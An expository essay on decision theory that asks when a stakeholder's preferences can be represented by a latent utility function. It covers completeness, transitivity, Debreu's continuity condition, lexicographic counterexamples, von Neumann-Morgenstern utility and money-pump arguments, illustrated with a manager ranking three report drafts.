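# Latent utility as a model of stakeholder preference: what it assumes and why the true function is unavailable

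## What it means to give a stakeholder a utility function

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. Economists use utility functions to model what consumers buy, and designers of automated systems use them to represent what a client wants. The stakeholder is the person whose satisfaction the function models. She rarely writes the function down. The people or machines working for her assume that it exists, treat her answers and choices as evidence about it, and act on an estimate.

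### Three drafts

A manager asks for a report and receives three drafts, A, B and C. She cares about accuracy, brevity and tone. The drafts rank A, B, C from best to worst on accuracy. They rank B, C, A on brevity and C, A, B on tone. Each draft is therefore best on one criterion and worst on another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses "preference" to mean a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to the manager, who could prefer report C even if report A were better by every professional standard. It is comparative because it always relates two things, so "C is good" does not express a preference.

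The basic relation is *weak preference*. A ≽ B means that the manager finds A at least as good as B. For any two drafts one can put the question both ways round, and her two answers fix her attitude to the pair:

| Is A at least as good as B? | Is B at least as good as A? | Her attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for A (A ≻ B) |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for B (B ≻ A) |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference (A ~ B) |
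| No | No | Incomparability |

The manager may shrug either because she is indifferent, meaning she judges the drafts equally good, or because she finds them incomparable and can't reach a judgment. Suppose someone corrects one misspelling in B. If she was indifferent before, she should now prefer B. If she couldn't compare a precise but curt draft with a friendly but sloppy one, the correction probably won't help her choose.

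*Completeness* requires that for every pair of options, at least one is weakly preferred to the other. It excludes the last row of the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts failures of completeness by whether and how they could be resolved. The manager may not have read C's appendix, and would have a definite ranking once she did. She may be able to settle the ranking in more than one way, with nothing about her determining which. Or she may be unable to settle it because the options differ in values that she cannot compare; the encyclopedia's example is a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. A missing ranking is often harmless, as when a manager knows that A is the best of the three and so doesn't need to rank B against C.

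*Transitivity* is the condition that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. Even a careful person can violate it, as the three drafts show. Suppose the manager prefers, in each pair, the draft that wins on more of her three criteria. A beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on brevity and tone. Her preferences form a cycle, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, so whichever draft she picks, she strictly prefers another.

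The manager can compare every pair of drafts on accuracy alone, brevity alone, or tone alone without contradicting herself. Contradictions arise when she combines these partial preferences into a total one, her preference all things considered, which is what a utility function for her normally represents. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause proved in 1986 that no rule for deriving total preferences from partial ones satisfies four plausible-looking conditions and also yields a complete and transitive result. Scoring each draft on each criterion and adding up the weighted scores does always produce a ranking, but the scores then have to record how much more accurate A is than B, and the value of brevity must not depend on the tone. Those are strong assumptions to make about her when she has only ever said which draft she likes better.

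### Numbers for a ranking

Suppose the manager does arrive at a ranking, A ≻ B ≻ C. A *utility representation* of this ranking assigns each draft x a number u(x) so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y, meaning she finds x at least as good as y. One such assignment is u(A) = 3, u(B) = 2 and u(C) = 1. A utility representation exists only if her preferences are complete and transitive.

A utility function that represents a ranking is never the only one that does. The numbers 9, 4 and 1 represent the same ranking, and so do 10, 9 and 1. A utility is *ordinal* when only the order of its numbers has meaning, so any transformation that keeps the order gives an equally good function. It is meaningless to say of an ordinal utility that A is three times as good as C, or that the step from C to B is as large as the step from B to A.

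This restriction matters when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the manager must choose between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. If the utilities of A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1, the toss has an average utility of 2, the same as B. If they are 9, 4 and 1, the toss averages 5, which is more than B's 4. If they are 10, 9 and 1, it averages 5.5, well below B's 9. All three sets of utilities represent the same ranking but lead to different recommendations, so the ranking alone is not enough to decide whether to take the toss. That decision requires a *cardinal* utility, whose differences also have meaning, as differences in temperature do. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to construct one by asking for the person's preferences among gambles.

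A latent utility, written U*, is one that nobody observes directly. The manager's colleagues see which draft she sends on and hear what she says about the others, and they infer the rest. Even a utility function that only ranks three drafts can be latent, because the ranking itself may be hidden.

### From measured pleasure to a record of a ranking

Economists used to start from utility rather than from the ranking. They held that people seek pleasure and that a person prefers A to B because A brings more of it. On the usual account, William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger, Léon Walras and others treated utility as measurable in this way from about 1870 to 1910, while Vilfredo Pareto began a turn to ordinal utility around 1900 that John Hicks completed in 1939. That account may be too neat. Bocconi University's *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists?* reports the historian Ivan Moscati's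 view that today's division between cardinal and ordinal utility has strongly influenced it. In the classical view, measuring something meant finding its numerical ratio to a unit, which is more than modern cardinal utility requires.

Pareto complained that nobody had an accurate procedure for measuring pleasure. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, thought a logical point was more important. We can derive a person's scale of preferences from her utility function, but not the reverse, because many functions yield the same scale. Successive positions on it might carry the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, or 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, and nothing in her behaviour could favour one series over another. On this view, better instruments would not help, at least so long as the evidence consists of which option she prefers to which.

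Hicks and Allen then replaced marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more of a good, because its size depends on how utilities are numbered. They used the marginal rate of substitution instead, which is the quantity of one good that would just compensate a person for losing a small unit of another. For the manager, this might be the number of extra pages she would accept to remove one more factual error. An ordinal theory can use this rate because it stays the same however one renumbers her utilities.

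The change also cut economics off from psychology. Bruni and Sugden (2007) point out in *The road not taken* that neoclassical economics rested on theoretical and experimental psychology until Pareto recast it as a separate science of rational choice. Hicks and Allen did not complete the separation, because the people in their theory still have preferences in the everyday sense, as evaluations they make before they act.

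Paul Samuelson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, pressed the criticism further in a 1938 article in *Economica*. He argued that if introspection does not tell us how utility behaves, many will doubt that it tells us how indifference behaves either, and so even the most modern analysis "shows vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed to start again from choices alone. Economists often cite the article as the founding document of a behaviourist programme that would get rid of mental states altogether. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, finds this image of the young Samuelson misleading, because Samuelson advocated ordinal utility from around the middle of 1938. The programme has continued despite the doubts about its founder, and economists and philosophers still disagree about what a preference is.

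### Two readings of the same function

On the mental reading, A ≻ B describes an attitude that the manager has before anyone offers her a draft and that helps explain why she takes A. On the choice-based reading, A ≻ B means only that she takes A, or would take it, when offered both drafts. This reading makes no claim about why she does so or whether anything in her mind corresponds to the symbol. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare the mental reading to the way physicists treat electrons, as real things that their theory describes even though nobody sees them directly.

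In 2008, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict form of the choice-based reading, which they called "mindless economics". They hold that only choices should count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. This view is appealing because it lets an economist who wants to predict purchases leave the workings of the mind to psychologists, and describe the choices of a firm or a committee in the same terms as those of a person.

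Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. They add that no science has a fixed stock of evidence, and cite John Harsanyi's 1955 remark that we have two indicators of another person's utility, the person's choices and the satisfaction or dissatisfaction they express. If both are admissible as evidence, utility can hardly be identical with one of them.

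Belief poses a further difficulty for the choice-based reading, as the philosopher Daniel Hausman has stressed. If someone swaps the covers of A and B, the manager will pick up B when she wants A, the accurate draft. On the choice-based reading she has revealed a preference for B, whereas on the mental reading she prefers A and is mistaken about which draft is which. A defender of the choice-based reading can make her choice look consistent by redescribing the option as "the draft in A's cover". But choosing that description requires knowing what she believed, and the choice-based reading was supposed to do without beliefs.

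There are intermediate positions. Functionalists identify a preference by the role it plays in weighing options and prompting action, without requiring it to be an inner experience. Others, such as the philosopher Johanna Thoma, think economists often have good reason to leave the causes of choice unspecified. This seems right for forecasting which draft the manager will send on, but less obviously right for predicting whether she will be glad she sent it.

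### What would make a utility "true"

The meaning of "true utility" depends on the reading. On the mental reading, U* represents a fact about the manager's mind, and her choices can get it wrong because she may be tired or misled by a cover. According to Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, many behavioural economists take a person's "latent preferences" as the benchmark and attribute decisions that depart from it to error. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), that this approach pictures a perfectly rational agent inside a shell of faulty psychology and takes the inner agent's rationality for granted. On another view, total preferences do not exist until someone asks for them. If the manager constructs her ranking while answering, and the wording of the question influences the result,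 then she had no earlier ranking for her answer to report or misreport.

On the choice-based reading, the manager's true utility is the function that fits everything she does and would do, so her choices cannot be mistaken about it. It is still latent, but only in the sense that we have not seen what she would do in situations that have not come up. Three drafts make four menus with more than one item: the three pairs and the full set. If she takes A from the full set, we can record A ≽ B and A ≽ C, but we learn nothing about B against C. If she takes A from the full set but rejects it for B when C is removed, we cannot say she made a mistake about her utility, because no utility function fits her choices.

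Only the mental reading allows for satisfaction, and even there the word has two senses. A preference can be satisfied when the thing preferred comes about, whether or not the person feels anything. The manager may want the archived copy to be accurate but never open the archive. Satisfaction can also mean a state of mind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly separates theories that equate welfare with getting what one wishes from theories that equate it with happiness or contentment. A list of choices can show that the manager got what she would have chosen, but not that she is pleased.

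Preferences in the mental sense don't always follow satisfaction either. People also prefer things out of concern for others, or from commitment to a tradition or a moral idea, as Amartya Sen argued in 1977. The manager might prefer A because she owes her readers the facts, even though she would enjoy C more. The utility function for her preferences would then differ from the one for her satisfaction, with A ranked highest in the first and C in the second.

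### The assumption in its modern form

*ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026), a paper on AI agents that work to a client's wishes, states the whole assumption. It posits a stakeholder with a latent ordinal utility function U*(y | x), which "measures satisfaction" with an output y given a task x. This wording makes utility something mental and treats preference and satisfaction as the same thing. For the manager, x might be the instruction to summarise the year for the board, and y one of the three drafts. The vertical bar means "given", so the ranking can change with the task, and the draft that comes first for the board may come last for the press office. Since the function is ordinal and ranks outputs for a given task, a value of 5 on one task and 3 on another does not mean that she was happier with the first.

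Masters and colleagues state that such a U* exists only if the stakeholder's preferences are complete and transitive. They add that it is typically not available "in explicit or closed form", that is, as a formula one could write down and evaluate. They give three reasons: U* may be incompletely specified, the stakeholder may reveal it only through sparse feedback, and it may change as her preferences drift. Whoever does the work must therefore rely on a *proxy utility*, an estimate of U* that may be wrong.

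Sparse feedback, drift and incomplete specification are different problems. Sparse feedback is a shortage of evidence, and asking the manager more questions would reveal more of her ranking. With drift, her ranking on Monday differs from her ranking on Friday, so there is no single ranking to find, though each may be complete and transitive. Incomplete specification is harder to classify. If it means that she has never spelled out her ranking, it is also a shortage of evidence. If it means that she has no ranking for some pairs of drafts, then completeness fails, and there is no U* for the proxy to approximate.

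## Why a utility function requires complete and transitive preferences

A utility function ranks options by assigning them numbers, so the preferences it represents must be complete and transitive, as the ordering of numbers is. Of any two numbers, at least one is at least as large as the other, and if r ≥ s and s ≥ t, then r ≥ t.

Suppose that u represents the manager's preferences, so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. The preferences must be complete, because the utilities of any two drafts x and y are numbers, so either u(x) ≥ u(y) or u(y) ≥ u(x), and hence either x ≽ y or y ≽ x. They must also be transitive, because if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then u(x) ≥ u(y) ≥ u(z), and hence x ≽ z. The argument holds for finitely or infinitely many drafts, as Fishburn (1970) states explicitly in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*.

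### Two ways to fail on three drafts

The manager who follows the majority of her three criteria prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A utility function for her would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) larger than itself. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, identify this pattern as the Condorcet paradox, in which majority voting produces a cycle even though every voter's ranking is consistent. Here the three criteria take the place of the voters. Her preferences are complete, because with three criteria and no ties one draft of each pair always wins on at least two, but they are not transitive. Philosophers often warn that such a person is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that she accepts one by one but that together leave her poorer. She lacks a utility function even if nobody offers her a trade.

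Suppose she is more cautious and prefers one draft to another only when it wins on all three criteria. This unanimity rule never produces a cycle. But A loses to B on brevity, B loses to C on tone, and C loses to A on accuracy, so she can't rank any pair. No single utility function can represent this, because equal values for A and B would mean she is indifferent, and unequal values would mean she prefers one of them. A set of several utility functions can record that she has no ranking.

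She could also put accuracy first and use brevity, then tone, only to break ties. This rule satisfies both axioms and gives A ≻ B ≻ C.

| How she combines the criteria | Complete? | Transitive? | Utility function for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of criteria | Yes | No | None |
| Unanimity of criteria | No | Yes | None |
| Accuracy first, the others as tie-breakers | Yes | Yes | 3, 2, 1 |

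### Building the function when options are finite

For a finite set of options, the two axioms are also sufficient, because we can write down a utility function. Let u(x) be the number of options that x is at least as good as, counting x itself. We have to show that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y.

Suppose x ≽ y. By transitivity, x ≽ z for every option z such that y ≽ z, so u(x) ≥ u(y).

Now suppose that x ≽ y does not hold. Then y ≽ x by completeness, and by transitivity y is at least as good as everything that x is at least as good as. The count for y also includes y itself, since completeness implies y ≽ y, but the count for x does not include y. So u(y) is larger than u(x) by at least one, and u(x) ≥ u(y) does not hold either. This finishes the proof.

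The same count still produces numbers when preferences violate an axiom. In the majority cycle, each draft is at least as good as itself and one other, so all three score 2. Under unanimity, each is at least as good as only itself, so all three score 1. Equal scores represent the manager as indifferent between the three drafts, which is wrong in both cases. Getting a score for every option is therefore no evidence that the person has a utility function.

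Rubinstein (2012) builds the function differently in *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory*. He assigns 1 to the worst options, removes them, assigns 2 to the worst of those remaining, and continues until none are left. Each stage needs transitivity, because a cycle has no worst member. If the manager ranks four drafts A ≻ B ~ B′ ≻ C, his method gives them 3, 2, 2 and 1, while counting gives 4, 3, 3 and 1. Both sets of numbers represent her ranking.

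### Can one start from strict preference instead?

Some authors state the theorem in terms of strict preference, without mentioning completeness. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) uses a latent utility function to predict people's preferences from data. It states that on a finite set, a utility function exists if and only if strict preference is asymmetric and negatively transitive. Asymmetry means that nobody prefers both x to y and y to x. Negative transitivity means that if x ≻ y, then for any third option z, either x ≻ z or z ≻ y.

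Benavoli and Azzimonti show that asymmetry is equivalent to completeness, although asymmetry sounds much easier to accept. The equivalence depends on their definition of weak preference, under which x ≽ y holds whenever the person does not strictly prefer y to x. Any pair she fails to rank therefore counts as indifference. Fishburn adopts the same convention and acknowledges that a person may be "indifferent" in his sense because she sees no real difference, is unsure, or finds the options incomparable.

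The demanding assumption is now negative transitivity. Fishburn gives the example of someone who thinks that about $1,000 is the best sum to allocate to a project. She prefers $955 to $950, but has no sure preference between $1,080 and either of those. Negative transitivity requires her to prefer $955 to $1,080 or $1,080 to $950, but she has neither preference. This is the same test for incomparability as the misspelling example, with $5 in place of the correction. So a person who can't compare some options may lack a utility function even when completeness isn't listed as an axiom.

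Someone who can't detect small differences may have intransitive preferences. Suppose that she prefers larger amounts but can't detect a difference smaller than 1. Rubinstein points out that she will be indifferent between 1.5 and 0.8, and between 0.8 and 0.3, but not between 1.5 and 0.3. A utility function would have to assign equal utilities to the amounts in each pair she can't tell apart, and therefore to 1.5 and 0.3, even though she prefers 1.5.

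### From finite to countable sets

Counting fails on an infinite set because an option may be at least as good as infinitely many others. If the set is countable, meaning that its members can be listed as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, Rubinstein's proof assigns the numbers one at a time, starting with u(x₁) = 0. If xₙ is indifferent to an earlier option, it receives the same number. Otherwise it receives a number between −1 and 1 that is above those of all the worse earlier options and below those of all the better ones. Completeness ensures that xₙ can be compared with each earlier option, and transitivity ensures that the numbers of the worse options all lie below those of the better ones. There is always room for a new number because only finitely many have been assigned, and between any two distinct numbers there is another.

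He never has to revise a number. To check any two options, one need only go far enough down the list to include both.

Every draft that anyone could write is a finite string of characters from a finite alphabet. We can list all such strings by length and then alphabetically, so the set of possible drafts is countable. For written work, completeness and transitivity are therefore sufficient as well as necessary for the U* that Masters and colleagues posit. Difficulties can arise only with options that vary continuously, as economists assume quantities of goods do.

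### Where the two axioms are not enough

When options lie on a continuum, a person can have complete and transitive preferences and still have no utility function. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, complained that finance textbooks had overlooked this and cited one by Fama and Miller that treated the two axioms as sufficient.

The standard counterexample uses *lexicographic* preferences, which rank options as a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. On a finite set, a utility function can represent them. Osborne and Rubinstein imagine a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats and a customer who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far left as possible. If r is the row and c the column, u = 50r − c + 1 represents her preferences. Moving back one row adds 50, more than she could lose by moving from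 one end of a row to the other.

Now let the manager score drafts for accuracy and tone, where each score can be any real number from 0 to 1. She prefers the more accurate draft and considers tone only when two drafts are equally accurate. Write (a, t) for a draft with accuracy a and tone t. Suppose some function u represented her preferences.

1. For each accuracy level a, she prefers (a, 1) to (a, 0). So u(a, 1) > u(a, 0), and there is an interval of numbers between these two utilities. Call it I(a).
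2. If b > a, she prefers even (b, 0) to (a, 1). So u(b, 0) > u(a, 1), and the whole of I(b) lies above the whole of I(a). Intervals for different accuracy levels never overlap.
3. Every interval contains a rational number, that is, a fraction of whole numbers. Pick one from each. Since the intervals do not overlap, this gives every accuracy level its own rational number.
4. One can arrange the rational numbers in a list, so we could now list all the accuracy levels too. But Georg Cantor proved that no list contains every real number from 0 to 1: given any such list, one can construct a number that differs from the first entry in the first decimal place, from the second entry in the second place, and so on. So u cannot exist.

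Osborne and Rubinstein credit the example to a footnote in a 1954 paper by Gerard Debreu. The proof works because a utility function would need a separate interval for every accuracy level. There are uncountably many levels, and that many intervals cannot fit on the number line without overlapping, however short they are. If there were only countably many levels, the nth level on a list could have an interval of length 1/2ⁿ, and all the intervals would fit between 0 and 1.

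The problem can arise without two criteria. In an example from Fishburn, the options are the numbers from −1 to 1, and a person prefers whichever is further from zero, choosing the positive one if the distances are equal. Each positive x then needs a higher utility than −x, which leaves an interval between the two utilities, and the intervals for different values of x do not overlap. The earlier proof then applies.

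A manager's preferences can lack a utility function even if she gives weight to tone. *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences* (Banerjee, 2018) extends Debreu's argument to people who first weigh several attributes together and then break ties. In the paper's example, a car buyer compares cars on a mix of safety and mileage, then chooses the one with the best mileage among those that tie. The result also covers a manager who ranks drafts by the sum of their accuracy and tone scores and breaks exact ties by tone. The sum alone would be a utility function, but with the tie-breaker, no utility function represents her preferences.

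If the manager rounds accuracy to whole percentage points p and still scores tone t on the continuum from 0 to 1, she does have a utility function. u = 2p + t represents her preferences, because one extra percentage point always outweighs any difference in tone. The counterexample only works for someone who notices differences in accuracy of any size and lets each of them override tone completely, and it is hard to believe that any real stakeholder does this.

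Still, the example shows that a preference can be easy to understand without having a utility function. Anyone can follow the rule "accuracy first, then tone." Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, proposes measuring how concisely a preference can be described with ordered lists of yes-or-no criteria, and argues that this is more informative than asking whether a utility function exists.

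### Debreu's continuity condition

Debreu's remedy was to require *continuous* preferences. If the manager strictly prefers x to y, she must prefer every option sufficiently close to x over every option sufficiently close to y. Lexicographic preferences violate this condition. She prefers (0.5, 1) to (0.5, 0), but her preference reverses if the accuracy of the better draft falls by any amount.

Debreu's theorem applies to options described by finitely many real numbers that form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two options stays within the set. If preferences over such a set are complete, transitive and continuous, a continuous utility function represents them. For our square of accuracy and tone scores, Rubinstein's proof goes roughly as follows.

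Suppose x ≻ y. Some option on the line between them must be strictly worse than x and strictly better than y. Otherwise, every point on the line would be either at least as good as x or no better than y, and repeatedly halving the line would produce points of both kinds arbitrarily close together, which continuity rules out. By continuity, we can also move the intermediate option slightly so that both its scores are rational while it stays ranked between x and y. Since only countably many options have rational scores, we can number them one by one as before, this time always using the midpoint of the available gap so that no gaps remain. Every other option then receives the least upper bound of the numbers assigned to the rational-scored options worse than it.

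Continuity guarantees a utility function, but a utility function can exist without it. If the manager rounds accuracy down to a whole percentage point and cares about nothing else, her preferences jump at each new point, but the rounded score is still a utility function for her. Fishburn proves that a weaker condition is necessary and sufficient. The preferences must be complete and transitive, and there must be a countable set of reference options such that, whenever x ≻ y and neither is indifferent to a reference option, some reference option lies strictly between them. The lexicographic manager would need a reference option for every accuracy level, which is more than a countable set can contain. Fishburn admits that his condition lacks "a simple, intuitive interpretation", which may be why economists usually assume continuity.

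No finite list of answers could show that someone's preferences are discontinuous, because a continuous function can pass through any finite set of points. But a few answers can contradict the other two axioms, transitivity and completeness. Three are enough to reveal a cycle, and one is enough if the person sincerely says she can't compare two options.

### How much freedom the numbers leave

Suppose u represents the manager's preferences and f is a strictly increasing function, so that f(r) > f(s) whenever r > s. Then x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), which holds exactly when f(u(x)) ≥ f(u(y)). So f(u) represents the same preferences.

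Conversely, if u and v both represent her preferences, then v is an increasing function of u. We can define this function, f, by letting it take u(x) to v(x) for every option x. This is consistent because she is indifferent between options with the same u, so they also have the same v. The function is increasing because she strictly prefers an option with a higher u, so it also has a higher v. Ordinal utility is therefore unique up to an increasing transformation. This transformation need only be defined on the values that u takes, and it can't always be extended to all real numbers. If u ranges over the numbers between 0 and 1 and v over all real numbers, f(2) would have to exceed every real number.

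A claim about ordinal utility is meaningful only if it remains true under every strictly increasing transformation of the utility function. Claims such as "A has the highest utility of the three" and "the worst possible draft from this gamble is better than the worst possible draft from that one" meet this condition, but claims about average utility do not.

That is why the coin toss between A and C looked better or worse than B depending on how one numbered the same ranking. B's utility is higher than the toss's average exactly when the gap between B and C is larger than the gap between A and B. With utilities of 3, 2 and 0, these gaps are 2 and 1, and B's 2 is higher than the toss's average of 1.5. Squaring the utilities to get 9, 4 and 0 changes the gaps to 4 and 5, and the toss's average of 4.5 is then higher than B's 4. An increasing transformation can stretch one gap and shrink the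 other as much as we like, so the ranking alone doesn't determine whether B is better than the toss.

The same problem arises when outcomes are certain. If one assistant delivers A one week and C the next, while another delivers B both weeks, comparing their average utilities uses the same arithmetic and is equally arbitrary.

This difficulty can also arise when someone estimates a utility function. Benavoli and Azzimonti treat utility as ordinal, but they also propose to predict a person's choice by picking the option with the highest expected utility, which requires a scale because it averages over the functions that might be hers. Her consistent answers to pairwise questions give only a ranking, so if they are all we have, the scale comes from the statistician's prior assumptions about which functions are likely. The estimated probability that A has a higher utility than B avoids the problem,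 because renumbering the options in a way that preserves her ranking does not change which of the two is higher.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern add

Averages of utility become meaningful once we know the person's preferences among gambles, or *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Rubinstein's version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires these preferences to be complete and transitive and to satisfy two further axioms.

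*Independence* requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change the preference between them. For any lotteries p, q and r, and any α strictly between 0 and 1, p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r, where αp + (1 − α)r means playing p with probability α and r otherwise. *Continuity* requires that a strict preference survive sufficiently small changes in the probabilities. So if p ≻ q ≻ r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

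By the theorem, there are then numbers v(z), one for each outcome z, such that the manager weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has an average v at least as high as the second. The proof shows how to find these numbers. Let v(A) = 1 for the best draft and v(C) = 0 for the worst. Suppose the manager can choose between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Then v(B) is the value of p at which she is indifferent, so if she is indifferent at p = 2/3, v(B) = 2/3.

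Independence lets us replace B with that gamble wherever it occurs. Suppose a lottery gives A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2. Replacing B adds 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 to the chance of A, so the manager finds the lottery exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C. We can reduce every lottery to a gamble between the best and worst drafts in this way, and she prefers the gamble with the higher chance of the best. That chance equals the average of v over the lottery's outcomes. Since 0.7 is more than 2/3, she prefers the lottery above to getting B for certain.

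Any two numbers will do for A and C as long as A's is higher, but B's must then be two thirds of the way from C's to A's. So v is unique up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant. For example, 3, 2 and 0 work for A, B and C, but their squares, 9, 4 and 0, do not. The squares would fit another manager, who is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 4/9 chance of A and a 5/9 chance of C. The two managers rank the drafts identically and differ only in their attitudes to gambles.

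Complete and transitive preferences among lotteries are not enough for this result. Suppose the manager judges every lottery by the worst draft it might produce. Her preferences are complete and transitive. But she prefers B for certain to any gamble with a tiny risk of C, so no probability below 1 makes her indifferent, and continuity fails. Rubinstein shows that this way of judging also violates independence. The utility of the worst possible draft gives her an ordinal utility function over lotteries, but no assignment of numbers to the drafts makes her rank lotteries by their average utility.

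The theorem also assumes that only the probabilities of the outcomes matter to the person, not the events that produce them. Rubinstein gives the example of an umbrella and a one-half chance of rain. Having an umbrella only when it rains and having one only when it is dry both give a one-half chance of having an umbrella, but nobody would regard them as equivalent. Describing the outcomes more fully, for example as "dry in the rain" and "wet in the rain", solves the problem.

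The encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* cautions that even when all the axioms hold, the resulting utility is cardinal only with respect to lotteries. The value v(B) = 2/3 records the gamble that the manager finds exactly as good as B. It may be that high because B satisfies her nearly as much as A does, or because she dislikes taking risks with a report for the board. Her preferences among gambles fit either explanation, so reading v as a measure of her satisfaction requires a further assumption about how satisfaction and risk are related.

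## Whether rationality requires completeness and transitivity

A theorem can show that the manager has no utility function, but not that she should have one. The cycle she gets into by following the majority of her criteria may be a mistake, or she may just have preferences that numbers can't represent. Economists have traditionally treated transitivity as a requirement of rationality. People have doubted completeness from the start, including some of those who made it an axiom.

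### The money pump

The most famous argument against cyclic preferences is that they can cost a person money. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, and *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells an example that Donald Davidson and two colleagues published in 1955. A dean has three contracts for a job candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the better title outweighs a $500 difference in salary. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a title. She holds A, and the dean charges $20 for each exchange.

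| Exchange | She gives up | She receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | $60 |

She wanted every exchange, yet she ends with the contract she started with and $60 less. The dean can now offer her C again.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies two easily missed premises in the money-pump argument. The first is that the candidate also has preferences among packages of contracts and money, such as "B, having paid $40". The second is that each exchange she prefers is still worth some further sum to her, however much she has already paid. The pump fails if she stops paying once she notices the missing $60. Gustafsson defends a modest version of the second premise, on which anyone who strictly prefers C to A must prefer it by some margin and so would pay at least a little for it. One objection is that she could simply change her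 preferences. Gustafsson replies that the argument has succeeded if she has to give up her cyclic preferences to keep her money.

He also does not think it matters that few people will ever meet such a dean, because whether someone's preferences are rational should not depend on whom she happens to meet.

### A candidate who looks ahead

Frederic Schick replied in 1986 that she could foresee the loss. Suppose she knows that the dean will make exactly these three offers. At the third, she would pay to exchange B for A. Accepting the second would therefore leave her with A and $60 poorer, while refusing it would leave her with C and only $20 poorer, so she would refuse. Knowing this, she accepts the first offer and pays only $20, for a contract she prefers. This reasoning from the last choice to the first is called *backward induction*.

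Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, arrange the offers so that looking ahead doesn't help. The candidate again holds A and knows all three offers in advance. Accepting any of them ends the negotiation, and if she refuses them all, she keeps A and pays nothing.

1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Exchange A for B, free of charge.
3. Exchange A for C, free of charge.

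She would accept the third offer because she prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore, in effect, a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A for $20 and B. She prefers A even at that price, so she pays $20 for something she could have kept for free.

Arif Ahmed proposed in 2017 that such a person should regulate herself by avoiding, where she can, any choice that might lead to an outcome she would not pick from the full list. Nobody would pick "A, $20 poorer" from a list that includes A, so she refuses the first offer. Gustafsson has a further pump for her, in which the dean will draw one of the three contracts for her by lot, with equal chances. Before the draw, she can pay him $20 to make no further offers. If she doesn't, he will offer, for $40, to exchange whichever contract she draws for the one she prefers to it. She would accept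 in every case, so refusing to pay now gives her the same chances of each contract at twice the price. She pays the $20, although she could have had the draw for nothing. Ahmed's rule can't help, because whether or not she pays now, she can expect an outcome she would not pick from the full list.

Her only way out is to resolve to refuse the later exchange, and then to refuse it even though she prefers to accept. Acting against her preferences is a considerable concession if she maintains that nothing is wrong with them.

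### Meaning and guidance

The money pump argument only works against cycles of strict preference. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that someone can also violate transitivity by preferring A to B while being indifferent between B and C and between C and A. Two further arguments address transitivity more generally.

Davidson argued in 1976 that transitivity is part of what "prefer" means. Unless someone can explain what it would mean to measure length with a number if "longer than" were not transitive, we must interpret "longer than" as transitive, and he thought the same holds for "preferred to". This is good advice for interpreting one puzzling answer, but the manager's cycle is easy to understand because she had a clear reason for each preference in it. Davidson's analogy shows that we can't measure her preferences as we measure lengths, but that alone is no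 reason to deny that she has them. Some philosophers also reject the analogy. A thing's length doesn't depend on what we compare it with, but *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (Raleigh, 2023) cites Larry Temkin's suggestion that value may be essentially comparative, so that how good a thing is does depend on the comparison.

The argument from guidance is that preferences should help a person choose, and the manager's cycle doesn't help her choose among all three drafts. The encyclopedia gives several replies. We have real preferences about how a lottery turns out, although we can't choose the outcome. Indifference doesn't guide choice either, and nobody thinks it irrational. Guidance also requires much less than transitivity. A person who prefers A to B and is indifferent between the other pairs can choose A or C from the full set, because there is no option she prefers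 to either. So this argument, too, is mainly an argument against strict cycles.

### Grains of sugar and a pain machine

Rubinstein's example showed that people who can't detect small differences may violate transitivity. The standard case is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. A drinker is indifferent between neighbouring cups but clearly prefers the first to the last, and this is not an error she could correct by taking more care.

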